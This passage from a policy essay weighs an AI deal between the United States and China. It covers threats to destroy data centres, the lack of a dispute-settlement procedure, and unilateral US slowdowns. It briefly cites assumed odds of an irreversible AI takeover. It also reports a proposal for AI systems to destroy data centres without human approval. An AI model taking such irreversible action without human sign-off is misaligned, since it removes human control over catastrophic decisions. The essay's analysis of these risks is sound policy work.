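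The economic cost would be enormous, because the other country would have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres. Otherwise the cheating country could quickly rebuild. Suppose China would count losing its AI industry as a loss of 30 and an American superintelligence as a loss of 100. China should act if it thinks the chance of that superintelligence is above 30 per cent. Once its economy depends so heavily on AI that the first loss would be 80, China should act only if the chance is above 80 per cent. The threat therefore becomes less credible as the overhang grows, even though the deal depends more on it then.

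Kokotajlo replies that destruction is supposed to be expensive, so that countries would use it only against something they feared more and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. If it were cheap, they would threaten it over tariffs. He concedes that the threat could fail, for example if a new American president were enthusiastic about AI, companies claimed to have solved safety, and other governments were unsure enough to let them proceed. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than in an unrestricted race, because it would have had several more years to study the danger. That is true only if those years reduce the risk by more than the extra compute raises it.

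Friedman objects that exposed data centres could encourage attacks. Countries might seize or sabotage them, or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear powers can wait because they keep submarines and other forces that can survive a first strike, but a country that expects to lose its data centres has to use them before that happens.

Attacking a rival's data centres first wouldn't save a country's own, though, because the rival keeps its missiles and stop codes elsewhere. The more plausible danger is that a country expecting an attack starts an intelligence explosion while it still has the chips. A country that depends less on AI than its rival could also gain from destroying both sides' data centres, even if nobody had cheated.

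A fast intelligence explosion would make false alarms more dangerous. If it took less than a day, governments would have no time to deliberate, and a country that cheated could copy its model elsewhere before its data centres were attacked. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually destroy data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat of attack more credible, but a single false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

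### A deal without a way to settle disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how countries would watch and threaten each other, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban. The essay asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and says that treaties normally narrow such disputes by setting procedures in advance, as the World Trade Organization does for trade.

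Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, so each government would find it harder to predict what might provoke the other.

An AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought transparency and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing, because they would be exposing their economies to their main rival without knowing what might trigger an attack.

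The critic has the stronger argument, since the missing rules affect whether a deal can start as well as how it works. A numerical cap would help with part of the problem, because both governments can check whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP more easily than they can agree on whether a method is safe. They could also agree in advance on a series of steps, starting with a temporary halt at the suspected site and a joint inspection, with destruction only as a last resort. But a cap wouldn't settle the dispute over AI that keeps learning, because that method might be dangerous in a much smaller model.

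Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, along with outside help in settling disputes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also phases in its rules. Starting small keeps T low at first, because neither country can gain much by cheating on a minor promise. It also shows each side how the other behaves. But AI developers may reach the dangerous level before the full rules take effect.

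### Limits by one country alone

The United States could limit its own developers without an agreement or inspectors in China, and it could lift the limit whenever it wanted. But a country that restrains itself while its rival races does worse than if both held back or both raced, so the United States could keep the limit only while it is ahead.

Lifland and colleagues put the United States' lead over China at four to eight months. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. This is a rough estimate from a proposal they wrote in about a week, but ChinaTalk's figures also suggest that copying matters a great deal.

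If the lead is six months and China needs 12 to close it, China is moving about half as fast as the United States had been. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would probably still catch up slowly, because its companies would have some new American work to copy and so would move a little faster than half speed. Kokotajlo suggests a milder slowdown. He would require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

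American companies can't yet keep out foreign intelligence services, so China might obtain a powerful new model soon after a company trains it. Lifland and colleagues think that if the companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead over China once models became much more capable.

The blog Continuations takes the opposite view about AI companies, arguing that none can slow down alone without losing its position, although all would gain by slowing down together. The same reasoning applies to countries if a lead of a few months is worth more than the safety work a country could do by giving it up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nobody knows whether the American lead will grow or shrink. China is already ahead in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots, and might close the gap sooner than a forecast based on its past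 copying suggests.

American limits alone could gain only about a year, even on the optimistic estimate, while an agreement with China might gain decades. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which a full-speed transition has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and American limits alone reduce that to about 40 per cent. Both figures are assumed, and a 40 per cent chance would still be appalling. But domestic limits could begin sooner than an agreement, and they would give auditors practice on American companies before either government had to trust them abroad. Kokotajlo now thinks that Plan A should have started with American regulation, followed by an approach to China if China went on racing.
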